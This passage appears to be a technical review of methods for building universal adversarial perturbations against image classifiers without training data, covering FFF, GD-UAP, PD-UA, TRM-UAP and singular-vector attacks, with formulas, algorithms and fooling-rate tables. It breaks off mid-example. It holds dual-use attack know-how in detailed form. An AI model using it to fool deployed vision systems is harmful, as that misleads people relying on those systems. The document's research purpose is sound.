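# Universal adversarial perturbations built without the training data

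## What a universal perturbation is, and what counts as making one without data

A universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) is a single faint pattern that changes an image classifier's answer on most images it is added to. The classifiers here are neural networks that sort photographs into categories. Researchers have known since 2013 that a small, carefully computed change to a photograph can make such a network mislabel it, even though a person sees no difference. The attacks known then required a new computation for each photograph. With a universal perturbation, the attacker computes the pattern once, in advance, and can then add it to any image.

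Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) built the first universal perturbations in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, using 10,000 of the classifier's own training photographs, which an outsider would rarely have. By 2017, researchers had a method that used none of these photographs, and others followed. These methods instead use the network's weights (the numbers set during training), noise or artificial images, or unrelated photographs.

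### Definition and measures

Write f(x) for the label that a network f gives to an image x, and δ for the perturbation, an array of the same size as the image whose entries the attacker adds to the pixel values. A universal perturbation satisfies two conditions:

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) for most images x

The first condition caps the size of the pattern: no pixel value may move by more than ε in either direction. Nearly everyone sets ε to 10 on the usual scale of 0 to 255 (some authors rescale the pixels and write 10/255), which is about 4% of the range. The second condition leaves "most" open, and the fooling rate puts a number on it:

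fooling rate = (test images with f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)) / (all test images)

The test images are normally the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, a labelled collection with 1,000 classes. Networks do not train on these photographs.

The fooling rate counts every changed label, including a switch from one wrong label to another. Such switches are possible because networks already mislabel some clean photographs. *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu, 2018) puts the accuracy of GoogLeNet, a standard test network, at about 70% on clean photographs, so it mislabels roughly three in ten without any perturbation. Random noise also changes some labels, which makes it a better baseline than zero. Noise within the same bound changed between 8.4% and 12.9% of labels on the six networks that Mopuri and colleagues tested, so a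 fooling rate of 10% is no better than random noise.

In a white-box test, the attacker has full access to the weights of the network under attack, the target, and builds the perturbation on it. In a black-box test, the attacker cannot inspect the target and builds the perturbation on a different network, the surrogate, hoping that it works on both. The fooling rate on the target is then called the transfer fooling rate. Mopuri and colleagues instead use "target CNN" for the network on which they optimize, even when they go on to attack a different one.

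Black-box conditions in this literature are less strict than the name suggests, because the surrogate and target networks have usually been trained on the same ImageNet images. Mopuri and colleagues criticized the cross-network tests of 2016 as only "semi white-box" because they assumed knowledge of the target's training data. Their own main cross-network results also come from pairs of networks trained on the same dataset.

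Data-free methods mostly act on the inside of the network, so describing them requires three terms. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across its input and records how well each filter matches at each position. The networks discussed here stack many such layers. Early filters respond to edges and textures, and later ones to more complex shapes. A layer's activations are its outputs for a given input. Many networks set negative outputs to zero before the next layer, so a large activation means a strong match with some filter. The logits are the network's final scores, one per class. The network assigns the label with the highest logit, and a last step converts the logits into probabilities.

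### Building one from training photographs

A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one label to each, and a decision boundary is where the label switches. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues start from an empty perturbation and push photographs over these boundaries one after another:

1. Add the current δ to a photograph. If its label has already changed, move on to the next.
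2. If not, compute the smallest extra change that carries the perturbed photograph over a boundary. An earlier attack on single images, DeepFool, gives a good approximation.
3. Add that change to δ, then bring δ back within the bound ε.
4. After a full pass through the photographs, measure the fooling rate on them, and make another pass if it is still too low.

The patterns computed from 10,000 photographs, about ten per class, changed the labels of between 77.8% (on VGG-19) and 93.7% (on VGG-F) of the validation photographs across six networks. None of the validation photographs were used to compute the patterns. When applied to a network other than the one they were computed on, the patterns changed between 39.2% and 74.0% of the labels. All six networks date from roughly 2012 to 2016, so the figures describe only networks of that period.

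Each correction in step 2 deals with the boundary near one photograph. The sum of the corrections works on new photographs only to the extent that the boundaries around them run in similar directions, and a small sample covers few of those directions. With 500 photographs, fewer than one per class, the fooling rate on GoogLeNet dropped from 78.9% to a little over 30%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues presented this as evidence that the patterns generalize well, and it is remarkable that the method works at all on classes it has seen no examples of. Mopuri and colleagues considered the dependence on sample size a weakness. They reran the published code on several networks with samples of 10,000, 4,000, 2,000, 1,000 and 500, and the fooling rate fell steeply as the sample shrank.

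The procedure needs images to push across decision boundaries, and Mopuri and colleagues found that it did not converge without them. When they gave it random noise in the normal pixel range instead, the resulting perturbation changed 10.56% of GoogLeNet's labels for photographs, compared with 10.29% for unoptimized noise. Optimizing a perturbation on noise evidently does not help it change the labels of photographs.

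Universal perturbations do not in general require thousands of images, as this algorithm did. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, instead looked for the input direction that most disturbs a layer inside the network, using the layer's Jacobian, the matrix of how much each activation changes when each pixel changes. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack*, report that this approach reached fooling rates above 60% with only 64 images. Later methods dropped the photograph-by-photograph corrections and adjusted δ directly, by gradient steps on batches of images. Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification*, trained perturbations this way against ResNet-50 with varying numbers of ImageNet photographs. The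 number made little difference, and 100 were enough for a high white-box rate. An attacker with even a small leak of the training set is therefore in a much better position than the 2016 results implied, though an attacker with no leak faces a harder problem.

### What "data-free" can mean

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack*, give the usual motive for studying the data-free case, which is that whoever runs a model is unlikely to release its training set, for reasons of security or secrecy. Definitions of the term vary more. Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, define data-independent techniques as those that use no images from the distribution on which the target model was trained. Lee, Song and Son (2025), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic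 Prior*, are stricter, describing a perturbation generated from random noise alone, without any prior knowledge of the data. In practice, the label covers four levels of access.

Some methods use only the network's weights. Without photographs there are no labels to flip, so in GD-UAP, Mopuri and colleagues look for the pattern that produces the largest activations throughout the network when that pattern is the only input. Another family of methods uses the weights to synthesize images, called class impressions, that the network confidently assigns to a chosen class, and then treats them as training images.

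**Weights plus the mean and range of the pixels.** A perturbation has values between −10 and 10, while a photograph runs from 0 to 255, so a pattern tuned in isolation must later work when added to a signal more than ten times as strong. GD-UAP therefore has a variant that adds the pattern to random noise during the optimization. The noise has the same mean as the training data and a spread that puts 99.9% of its values between 0 and 255. Mopuri and colleagues call this the range prior. The mean does come from the training set, but it reveals almost nothing about any one photograph, and people who run a model often need it anyway to prepare their inputs. On GoogLeNet, the white-box fooling rate was 58.62% with weights alone and 83.54% with the same objective and real training photographs. The range prior reached 71.44%, which closed about half that gap.

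**Weights plus artificial images.** Zhang and colleagues optimize the perturbation on random patchworks called jigsaw images, which are smooth within each patch and mix coarse and fine patterns as photographs do. They describe the result as strictly data-free. The design draws on general knowledge of what photographs look like but uses no actual photographs. *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026) still uses "data-free" in this sense. It optimizes a pattern, meant to stop others from editing a picture with AI, on Gaussian noise or jigsaw images, though the method does start from one chosen target image.

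In one setting, the attacker has the model's weights and uses a proxy dataset, meaning real images from another source, such as Microsoft's COCO collection of everyday scenes. *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (2020) claims to be the first work to produce targeted universal perturbations, which steer the model's predictions towards one chosen class, without the original training data.

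Papers disagree about whether this last level counts as data-free. The survey by Zhang and colleagues lists results obtained with COCO photographs among the data-free methods, while *TRM-UAP* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2023) classes training on proxy datasets as data-dependent. The survey's grouping makes more sense for security, since anyone can download COCO and the attacker still doesn't see the owner's training data. But the distinction in *TRM-UAP* matters for explaining why the perturbations work, because real photographs of any subject share edges, textures and objects that noise lacks. A comparison table that mixes the levels under one heading will make the methods with more access to data look better designed than they are.

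### Photographs used for stopping and tuning

Data can also enter outside the optimization itself. GD-UAP's objective has no natural stopping point, since activations can always grow a little more. Mopuri and colleagues therefore test the current pattern every few hundred steps on 1,000 photographs from Pascal VOC-2012, another public collection. They stop when the fooling rate there no longer improves, and keep the best recent version. They argue, fairly, that any attacker could find 1,000 unrelated images, but "weights only" then describes the objective and not the whole procedure. Liu and colleagues describe TRM-UAP as using no real data samples during training, but they similarly use a surrogate dataset to test for convergence.

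Lee and colleagues' PSP-UAP crops pieces out of the unfinished perturbation and treats them as images. It comes closer to using the withheld training data, because they chose its settings on ImageNet training photographs, including a random 1,000 for choosing the image transformations and the number of crops. Other settings vary by surrogate. For example, the share of convolutional layers included in the objective ranges from 20% for one network to 100% for three others. An attacker without the training set could not have tuned the method this way.

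Lee and colleagues also ran the method with one setting, a temperature used in weighting the crops, fixed at the same value for every surrogate, which partly shows how much tuning inflates the results. For perturbations built on ResNet-152, fixing the temperature lowered the average fooling rate over five networks, including the surrogate, from 79.29% to 77.24%. The largest drop for any surrogate was about two and a half percentage points, and the fixed value did marginally better for GoogLeNet. The transformation settings mattered little except at extreme values. Tuning therefore does leak some information from the data, but the effect looks small for the settings they varied, and unrelated photographs would probably work for tuning too.

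The table sets out what each family needs besides the weights of a surrogate.

| Method family | What it needs besides weights | Usual label |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing training images over decision boundaries | Thousands of training photographs | Data-dependent |
| Singular vectors of a layer's Jacobian | A few dozen photographs | Data-dependent, low-data |
| Maximizing activations | Nothing, or pixel mean and range; in GD-UAP, also 1,000 unrelated photographs to decide when to stop | Data-free |
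| Class impressions | Nothing; the images come from the weights | Data-free |
| Artificial images | Noise, jigsaw images or crops of the perturbation; in some methods, photographs for stopping or tuning | Data-free |
| Photographs from other datasets | A proxy dataset such as COCO | Disputed |

Every row assumes a trained surrogate. In these experiments, the surrogate was trained on ImageNet, the same photographs used to train the target, so even the strictest data-free attack depends indirectly on the training data.

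Two questions remain. The first is why a perturbation fitted to one network's weights would also change the labels given by networks with different architectures that the attacker cannot access. The second is what an owner gains by keeping a training set secret if an attacker does not need it, and whether the answer changes when no surrogate model trained on similar data is available.

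## Maximizing activations across many layers

The first data-free method, *Fast Feature Fool* (Mopuri and Garg, 2017), left labels out of its objective because there were no photographs to label. It fed the network the perturbation alone, as if it were an image, and adjusted the perturbation to maximize the activations at every convolutional layer.

Each layer works only with the outputs of the layer before it. If the pattern makes an early filter respond to a texture that the photograph does not contain, the next layer receives that false response along with the true ones, so its own filters also respond wrongly. Mopuri and Garg expected these errors to build up with depth until the network could no longer tell one photograph from another. The method therefore rests on the assumption that a pattern that strongly excites the network by itself will also disturb the network's response to a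 photograph.

### Fast Feature Fool and the log of a product

The method, usually shortened to FFF, minimizes this loss while keeping δ within the bound ε:

L(δ) = −log( m₁(δ) × m₂(δ) × … × m_K(δ) )

Here mᵢ(δ) is the mean activation of layer i when the input is δ, and K is the number of layers included. Mopuri and Garg take the mean after the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which sets negative outputs to zero, so the mean is never negative. In simple networks they include every convolutional layer. GoogLeNet consists largely of blocks that run filters of several sizes side by side and join the results, so for that network they include each block's joined output and any convolutional layers outside the blocks. They leave out the final fully connected layers, which do the classifying, because the convolutional layers proved sufficient.

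The log of a product equals the sum of the logs, so the loss equals −(log m₁ + log m₂ + … + log m_K). The change in the loss therefore depends on the relative change in each layer's activation, not the absolute change. Doubling any layer's activation adds 0.693 to the sum of logs, whatever its starting level. If one layer's activation is 2 and another's is 100, raising the first to 3 adds log(3/2) = 0.405, while raising the second to 101 adds only log(101/100) = 0.010. In a plain sum of activations, both changes would add 1.

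Activations can differ greatly in scale from layer to layer, so with a plain sum the optimizer could make most of its progress on the layer with the largest activations and little on the others. With the log, the gradient from each layer is divided by that layer's activation, so a layer with small activations strongly influences the pattern until its activations grow. Mopuri and Garg report that the product gave stronger perturbations than a sum did, though they give no figures. The log also avoids computing a product of many small numbers, which comes too close to zero for a computer to handle well.

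The method starts from random values between −10 and 10, improves the pattern by gradient steps, and clips it to the bound after each step. Pixels soon reach the bound and stay there, so every 300 steps the method shrinks the whole pattern to the range −5 to 5.

The share of labels changed ranged from 43.62% on VGG-19 to 81.59% on VGG-F. Computing a perturbation on one graphics card took between 54 and 128 seconds across three networks. The published code for pushing 10,000 training photographs over decision boundaries took between 58 minutes and almost four hours on the same networks.

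### GD-UAP's objective and algorithm

GD-UAP, the 2018 successor from the same research group, keeps the log of a product and replaces the mean activation with the l2 norm:

L(δ) = −log( ‖ℓ₁(δ)‖₂ × ‖ℓ₂(δ)‖₂ × … × ‖ℓ_K(δ)‖₂ )

Here ℓᵢ(δ) stands for all the activations of layer i after the ReLU, and the l2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. For a given mean, the norm is larger when the activation is concentrated in fewer units. Four units with an activation of 1 each have a mean of 1 and a norm of 2. If one unit is at 4 and the other three are at 0, the mean is still 1 but the norm is 4. The new loss therefore favours patterns that make some filters respond very strongly.

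The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Fill δ with random values between −10 and 10.
2. Feed δ to the network, whose weights stay fixed, and compute the loss from the chosen layers.
3. Compute how the loss changes with each value of δ, and take a gradient step that lowers it.
4. Clip every value back into the range −10 to 10.
5. Check for saturation. If the share of values stuck at ±10 has grown by less than 0.00001 since the previous step, halve the whole pattern.
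6. Every 200 or 400 steps, depending on the saturation check, run the stopping test on unrelated photographs described earlier.

The saturation check in step 5 is needed because the easiest way to lower the loss is to raise the contrast of the existing pattern. In a network of convolutions and ReLUs, doubling the input doubles every activation, apart from the effect of the layers' bias terms. Raising the contrast drives pixels to the bound, where clipping cancels any further outward step. Halving the pattern's values keeps its design and gives every pixel room to move again.

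FFF also halved the pattern, but on a fixed schedule. Mopuri and colleagues found this harmful late in a run, when 300 steps may be too few for the pattern to fill the range again. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has about 150,000 values, their algorithm halves the pattern only when fewer than two additional values reach the bound per step.

The method maximizes activations only in convolutional layers, which worked better than including the fully connected ones. In GoogLeNet and the ResNets, it uses the last layer of each block, which gave perturbations about as strong as using every layer inside the blocks and took less computation.

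The table gives the white-box fooling rates, in percent, that Mopuri and colleagues report for random noise, FFF, and GD-UAP with only the pattern as input.

| Network | Random noise | FFF | GD-UAP, pattern alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 12.9 | 80.92 | 84.88 |
| VGG-F | 12.62 | 81.59 | 85.96 |
| GoogLeNet | 10.29 | 56.44 | 58.62 |
| VGG-16 | 8.62 | 47.10 | 45.47 |
| VGG-19 | 8.40 | 43.62 | 40.68 |
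| ResNet-152 | 8.99 | – | 29.78 |

GD-UAP did slightly worse than FFF on VGG-16 and VGG-19, so the new norm did not help everywhere. A direct comparison of the two losses used training photographs as background and the same improved optimizer for both. The l2 norm did better on all three networks tested, with 91.54% against 88.35% on CaffeNet, 77.77% against 72.68% on VGG-16 and 66.68% against 65.43% on ResNet-152. This shows an advantage when photographs are available, but the method was designed to work without them.

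The fooling rates also fall with depth. GD-UAP changed about 85% of the labels predicted by CaffeNet and VGG-F, which have five convolutional layers each, but only 30% of those predicted by ResNet-152. This is evidence against the explanation that false features simply accumulate from layer to layer, since the deepest network would then be the easiest to fool. The same loss reached 66.68% on ResNet-152 when photographs served as background, so the network is not especially robust. Patterns that fool it exist within the bound, but optimizing the pattern alone fails to find them.

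Because the loss doesn't use labels, Mopuri and colleagues could also apply it unchanged to networks that assign a class to every pixel and to networks that estimate distance from a single photograph. The resulting perturbations disrupted both far more than random noise did.

### From the pattern alone to a photograph

To check whether errors do build up, Mopuri and colleagues measured how far the perturbation moves each layer's activations on photographs, relative to their original size:

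relative change at layer i = ‖ℓᵢ(x + δ) − ℓᵢ(x)‖₂ / ‖ℓᵢ(x)‖₂

On VGG-16 this rose steadily from the early layers to the late ones, as the idea behind the method predicts.

Mopuri and colleagues tested whether local linearity explains why the response to δ alone should indicate the change in a photograph's features, and they rejected that explanation for VGG-16. Let F be the output of the last convolutional layer. If the network were locally linear, F(x + δ) would be close to F(x) + F(δ) for a photograph x, and a large F(δ) would carry over in full. In their test, the size of F(x + δ) − F(x) was not close to the size of F(δ).

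The ReLU is one reason the two can differ. Suppose a unit receives +3 from the pattern. If the photograph contributes +5, the pattern raises the unit's output from 5 to 8, which is its full effect. If the photograph contributes −5, the total is −2, and the ReLU outputs zero with or without the pattern, so the pattern has no effect. How much of F(δ) remains therefore depends on which units the photograph already activates.

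Mopuri and colleagues found that the change in a photograph's features correlated strongly with the response to δ alone as the optimization went on. An attacker can measure the response to δ without any photographs, so it can serve as a proxy for the change in features. The evidence is limited, though, because the measurements were taken during an optimization on one network. Both quantities start small and grow as the pattern improves, so they would correlate to some extent anyway. The result does not establish that, of two finished patterns, the one with the larger response will change more labels.

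They also measured the relative change at the input to VGG-16's final classification layer, averaged over 1,000 validation photographs. With the pattern optimized alone, the change was 0.867 and the fooling rate was 45.47%. With the range prior (random noise as background), they were 1.142 and 63.08%, and with training photographs, they were 3.169 and 77.77%. A value above 1 means that the perturbation moves the features by more than their original length. The fooling rate rose with the relative change, but far from proportionally, since nearly tripling the change from 1.142 to 3.169 added less than 15 percentage points. The figure of 0.0006 for random noise looks wrong, because a 0.06% shift in the features is hard to reconcile with noise changing 8.62% of labels.

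If small errors grow as they pass through the layers, a network whose early layers cannot magnify them should be harder to fool. Mopuri and colleagues tested this on a hybrid network that begins with a scattering transform, a fixed set of filters that never increases the distance between two inputs. Perturbations built on VGG-13 without any prior changed 28.91% of the hybrid's labels and 35.08% of ResNet-18's. Perturbations built on ResNet-18 changed 25.30% of the hybrid's labels and 37.82% of VGG-13's. The hybrid was only moderately more robust in both cases, and part of the difference may arise because its unusual architecture resembles the surrogate less closely than the ordinary network's does. They did not optimize a perturbation against the hybrid itself, which would have been a more demanding test.

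### Counting the values that the ReLU removes

FFF and GD-UAP both measure activations after the ReLU. A unit with a negative value then contributes nothing to the loss, and it contributes no gradient either, so the optimizer cannot tell that a slightly different pattern would switch the unit on. The dilated loss, which Sam and colleagues proposed in 2019, measures the layer one step earlier. As Zhang and colleagues describe it in their survey, the objective is to maximize the norm of a layer's values before the ReLU:

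maximize ‖zᵢ(δ)‖₂, where ℓᵢ(δ) = max(zᵢ(δ), 0)

For a layer of two units with values 3 and −4, the norm is 3 after the ReLU and 5 before it. Using the norm before the ReLU lets the second unit affect the optimization, but the gradient pushes it further down, from −4 towards −5, because that also increases the norm. This may still help the attack. When a photograph would normally activate that unit, a strongly negative contribution from the pattern can keep it inactive, which removes a true feature instead of adding a false one.

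The survey lists white-box fooling rates on VGG-19 of 52.0% for the dilated loss, 43.6% for FFF and 64.7% for GD-UAP. The GD-UAP figure comes from the variant with a noise background. GD-UAP's rate with the pattern alone, 40.68%, is the closer comparison, and the dilated loss exceeds it by about 11 points. These figures come from separate papers, and differences in the optimization may explain some of the gap.

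### PD-UA: model uncertainty and a texture to start from

Liu, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Prior Driven Uncertainty Approximation*, objected to something else. When a method tries to excite every unit, many of the units respond to much the same thing, and the optimizer keeps working on these duplicates. They argue that the duplicates can weaken the gradient or even reverse it. Their method, PD-UA, uses dropout, which switches off a random selection of units on each pass through the network:

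U(δ) = Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/T) Σₜ −log( ‖fᵢⱼ(δ)‖₂ × zᵢⱼₜ )

Here fᵢⱼ(δ) is the response of unit j in layer i, and zᵢⱼₜ is 0 if the unit is switched off on pass t and 1 otherwise. The formula averages over T = 10 passes with a dropout probability of 0.1. As written, it takes the log of zero for every switched-off unit, so it makes sense only if those units are skipped.

Liu, Ji and colleagues describe U as a measure of the model's uncertainty, reasoning that the network is less certain when more units are active. This is a loose use of the term, since dropout usually measures uncertainty by how much the network's output varies between passes, whereas this loss averages the strength of the responses. The more important difference from GD-UAP is that the loss applies the log to each unit separately. The arithmetic of 2 and 100 therefore holds within a layer as well as between layers, so strengthening a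 weakly active unit lowers the loss more than strengthening a highly active one by the same amount.

The second part of the method replaces the random start. Networks trained on ImageNet rely heavily on texture when they classify, so Liu, Ji and colleagues start from an artificial texture of repeated shapes, which VGG-16 by itself labels "honeycomb" with 100% confidence. An added term keeps the pattern close to that texture during the optimization:

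L(δ) = U(δ) + ρ × E[ Gᵢⱼ(δ) − Gᵢⱼ(δ₀) ], where Gᵢⱼ(δ) = Σₖ Fᵢₖ(δ) Fⱼₖ(δ)

δ₀ is the texture image, and Fᵢₖ is the activation of filter i at position k in one layer of VGG-16. Each entry of G records how strongly two filters respond at the same positions, summed over the whole image. This captures which textures are present and ignores where they are. The weight ρ is 0.001. (The printed formula has no square or absolute value around the difference, which it would need in order to work as a distance.)

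They tested the parts separately, with no background behind the pattern. The table gives white-box fooling rates, in percent, for three of their six networks.

| Perturbation | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture image, with no optimization | 40.66 | 43.69 | 22.96 |
| GD-UAP, random start | 51.61 | 45.47 | 35.59 |
| Uncertainty loss, random start | 61.41 | 48.46 | 38.87 |
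| GD-UAP with the texture prior | 58.37 | 51.63 | 63.71 |
| Full PD-UA | 67.12 | 53.09 | 65.84 |

On ResNet-50, adding the texture to GD-UAP raised the fooling rate by 28 points, and switching to the uncertainty loss added only two more. The pattern was similar on the deepest network in the study, where the texture added 21 points. On GoogLeNet, the uncertainty loss contributed somewhat more than the texture. With a random start, the uncertainty loss improved on GD-UAP by an average of 3.8 points across all six networks.

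Even that gain may not come from dropout, since Liu, Ji and colleagues report that ordinary dropout and no dropout performed about as well as their version. They also changed the optimizer to filter fine detail out of each gradient before applying it. When they filtered out the coarse part instead, the rate on ResNet-50 fell from 65.84% to 49.53%.

The texture result helps explain why GD-UAP did so poorly on deep networks. Its loss has many local optima, and an optimizer that starts from random noise settles in a bad one. Mopuri and Garg saw a mild form of this in 2017, when starting from a finished VGG-F perturbation improved their results on three deeper networks by a little over two points each. On ResNet-50, Liu, Ji and colleagues got 59.33% from a start of that kind and 38.87% from random noise. They also tried starting from eight simple textures made of circles, lines, squares, triangles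 and diamonds. The final rates ranged from 45.8% to 65.8%, a wider spread than most of the differences between losses.

Even without optimization, the texture changed 43.56% of VGG-19's labels, slightly more than the 40.68% changed by a GD-UAP pattern optimized from noise. The patterns these methods find are evidently, in part, repeated textures that an attacker could draw without access to the network.

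### TRM-UAP: a ratio, and fewer layers

TRM-UAP (2023) responds to two features of the earlier losses: they ignore negative values, and they treat shallow and deep layers alike. Liu, Feng and colleagues split the values of each convolutional layer before the ReLU into a positive part, Cᵢ⁺, and a negative part, Cᵢ⁻. They then increase the first and shrink the second:

maximize Σ log‖Cᵢ⁺(δ)‖₂ (layers 1 to p) − α × Σ log‖Cᵢ⁻(δ)‖₂ (layers 1 to q)

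With α = 1 and p = q, this is the log of the product of the layers' positive-to-negative ratios. GD-UAP is the special case where p covers every layer and q is zero.

The negative term supplies the gradient that GD-UAP lacks. A unit at −0.1 adds nothing to GD-UAP's loss. In TRM-UAP, shrinking the negative part moves that unit towards zero, and once it crosses zero, the positive term pushes it higher. The dilated loss drives the same unit further below zero. A ratio is also less sensitive to contrast alone, since doubling the pattern roughly doubles both parts and barely changes the ratio.

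To test the negative term, Liu, Feng and colleagues removed it and left the positive term unchanged, using ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet as surrogates. The fooling rates fell by roughly 8 to 18 points. This is good evidence for the ratio, at least with these two surrogates.

Liu, Feng and colleagues use the cut-offs p and q to leave out the deep layers, because early filters are much alike in most image networks while later ones are more specific to one network. They chose the settings for each network separately. The positive term covers all the layers of AlexNet, the first 80% in the two VGG networks, 60% in GoogLeNet and only 30% in ResNet-152. The negative term covers between 20% and 80%, and α ranges from 0.5 to 1.5. The perturbation can still disturb deep layers that are left out of the loss. On VGG-19, the version with separate cut-offs produced larger positive activations over the whole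 network than the version that optimized every layer.

In another experiment, they built one VGG-16 perturbation from the first 80% of the layers and one from the last 20%. VGG-16 labelled the first pattern "theater curtain" when shown it alone, and most often gave the same label to photographs with the pattern added. It labelled the second pattern "obelisk" alone, but the most common label for photographs with that pattern was "brass". The whole approach assumes that a network's response to the pattern alone predicts its response to perturbed photographs, and here that held only for the pattern built from the earlier layers. The two perturbations also use different numbers of layers, so the experiment does not separate the effect of layer depth from the effect of layer count.

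TRM-UAP reached white-box rates of 94.30% on VGG-16 and 67.46% on ResNet-152. When Liu, Feng and colleagues reran GD-UAP in their own software, it reached 90.01% and 45.96%. TRM-UAP also trains on increasingly complex artificial images, so the remaining gap can't be attributed to the loss alone. Their table gives GD-UAP an average of 64.65% over five networks, but the five listed rates average 70.9%, which reduces TRM-UAP's average lead from about 22 points to 15.5.

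The new GD-UAP figures show how hard it is to compare results across papers. On VGG-16, Mopuri and colleagues' best result without photographs was 63.08%, but the later run reached 90.01%. On GoogLeNet, the rate fell from 71.44% to 45.87%. Using different software and trained copies of the same architecture can apparently change a result by more than a new loss does. PD-UA's rate on VGG-16 also varies between papers. It is 53.09% in the survey by Zhang and colleagues and 70.69% in the TRM-UAP paper, because the second figure was obtained with a noise background. The TRM-UAP paper lists it beside a GoogLeNet figure obtained without one.

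The basic form of the objective has lasted. Lee and colleagues still summed the logs of layer norms in 2025. Their work focused on the images to which they added the pattern during optimization.

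## Following the directions that weight matrices amplify most

FFF, GD-UAP and their successors adjust a pattern by gradient steps until the network's layers respond strongly to it. Before its ReLU, a single layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and adds a constant, so one can use linear algebra to calculate directly which input the matrix enlarges most.

The largest singular value of a weight matrix W is the length (l2 norm) of the longest output W produces from an input of length 1. The input that produces this output is W's top right singular vector, v. For example, W = diag(3, 1) multiplies the first entry of an input by 3 and leaves the second unchanged, so its largest singular value is 3 and v = (1, 0).

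Adding δ to an input x changes the output by W(x + δ) − Wx = Wδ, which does not depend on x. For one linear layer, the same perturbation is therefore the strongest for every photograph, and an attacker can find it from the weights alone. In a whole network with ReLUs, the effect of δ can vary between photographs, because the photograph determines which units are on.

### Singular vectors of a Jacobian

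*Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* deals with the ReLUs by using a few photographs. For a small δ, the change in the output of layer i is approximately Jᵢ(x)δ, where Jᵢ(x) is the layer's Jacobian at photograph x. In a plain stack of convolutions and ReLUs, the Jacobian of layer i before its own ReLU is a product:

Jᵢ(x) = Wᵢ Dᵢ₋₁(x) Wᵢ₋₁ … D₁(x) W₁

Each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that the photograph switches on and a 0 for every unit that it leaves off. The weights are the same for all photographs, so the images are needed only for the D matrices. To find one pattern for many photographs, Khrulkov and Oseledets add up the effects:

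maximize Σⱼ ‖Jᵢ(xⱼ) δ‖_q^q subject to ‖δ‖_p = ε

The solution is a (p,q)-singular vector of the stacked Jacobians. The p-norm measures the size of the pattern, and the q-norm measures the size of its effect. With p = q = 2, the solution is an ordinary singular vector. Khrulkov and Oseledets chose p = ∞, which measures a pattern by its largest entry, because the usual bound applies to each pixel separately.

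The choice of norm changes the best direction even for W = diag(3, 1). If each pixel can change by at most 1, the ordinary singular vector (1, 0) gives an output of length 3, while the input (1, 1) gives the output (3, 1), whose length is √10, or about 3.16. Under this per-pixel bound, leaving one pixel unchanged does not allow a larger change to another, so the best direction for a fixed l2 length is no longer the best. An image has so many pixel values that a pattern concentrated in a few of them would use almost none of the change the bound allows.

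The choice of q also affects which pattern has the larger effect, because a high q gives most weight to the units that change most. Suppose one pattern changes two units by (3, 1) and another changes them by (2.5, 2.5). The second effect is larger with q = 2 (3.54 against 3.16), but the first is larger with q = 10 (3.00 against 2.68). Khrulkov and Oseledets used q = 10 in most of their tests.

They find the solution with a version of the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a trial pattern by the matrix and its transpose:

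1. Multiply the current pattern by the stacked Jacobians.
2. Raise the size of each resulting entry to the power q − 1, keeping its sign.
3. Multiply by the transpose, which carries the result back to pixel space.
4. With p = ∞, keep only the signs, and repeat until the pattern settles.

Scaling the pattern to the bound therefore sets every pixel to +10 or −10. For an early layer of VGG-19 and 64 photographs, the stacked matrix would fill about 30 terabytes, but software for computing gradients can supply the products without storing it.

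With 64 photographs and the best layer for each network, the method changed 52% of labels on VGG-16, 60% on VGG-19 and 44% on ResNet-50. With 16 photographs, it still changed 56% on VGG-19. The published code for pushing photographs over decision boundaries changed only about 20% of labels with 128 photographs.

A larger singular value did not reliably mean a higher fooling rate. In VGG-16, the pattern from a third-block layer with a singular value of 6,283 changed 50% of labels, while the pattern from a second-block pooling layer with a singular value of 1,166 changed 52%. Part of the difference in singular values may reflect the scale of each layer's activations. Layers near the input generally gave stronger patterns, perhaps because fewer ReLUs come before them, which makes the linear approximation more accurate.

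Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets (2024), in *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack*, retested the method on newer networks, using 256 photographs and searching for the best layer and q. The method changed 50.05% of labels on ResNet-101, 35.93% on ResNet-152 and 26.01% on a vision transformer, a network that relates patches of an image to one another rather than using convolutions. On EfficientNet-B3 it changed 13.49%, little more than random noise does on older networks. A low q worked better for most of these models, whereas in the original tests on VGG-19 the fooling rate rose with q up to about 5.

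### IntriUAP: a target direction for every layer

Yan and Tian (2025), in *Data-Free Universal Attack by Exploiting the Intrinsic Vulnerability of Deep Models*, remove the need for photographs by treating each weight matrix separately. For each linear layer k, their method, IntriUAP, computes vₖ, the right singular vector with the largest singular value. It then looks for one pattern whose effect at every layer lines up with that layer's vₖ.

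Their justification uses the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can increase the distance between two inputs. For a linear layer, this factor is the largest singular value. A ReLU has a constant of 1, so it never moves two inputs further apart. Yan and Tian consider networks made only of linear layers and nonlinear steps with a constant of 1, and prove that

Lipschitz constant of the network ≤ σ₁ × σ₂ × … × σ_K

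where σₖ is the largest singular value of layer k. They conclude that the linear layers are responsible for the network's vulnerability and that an attacker can concentrate on them.

To apply this to an image network, they need to write its layers as matrices. Each row of a convolution's matrix holds the same filter weights, shifted by one position. Take a row of four pixels and a filter that subtracts each pixel's right-hand neighbour from it, wrapping around at the end:

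(1, −1, 0, 0)
(0, 1, −1, 0)
(0, 0, 1, −1)
(−1, 0, 0, 1)

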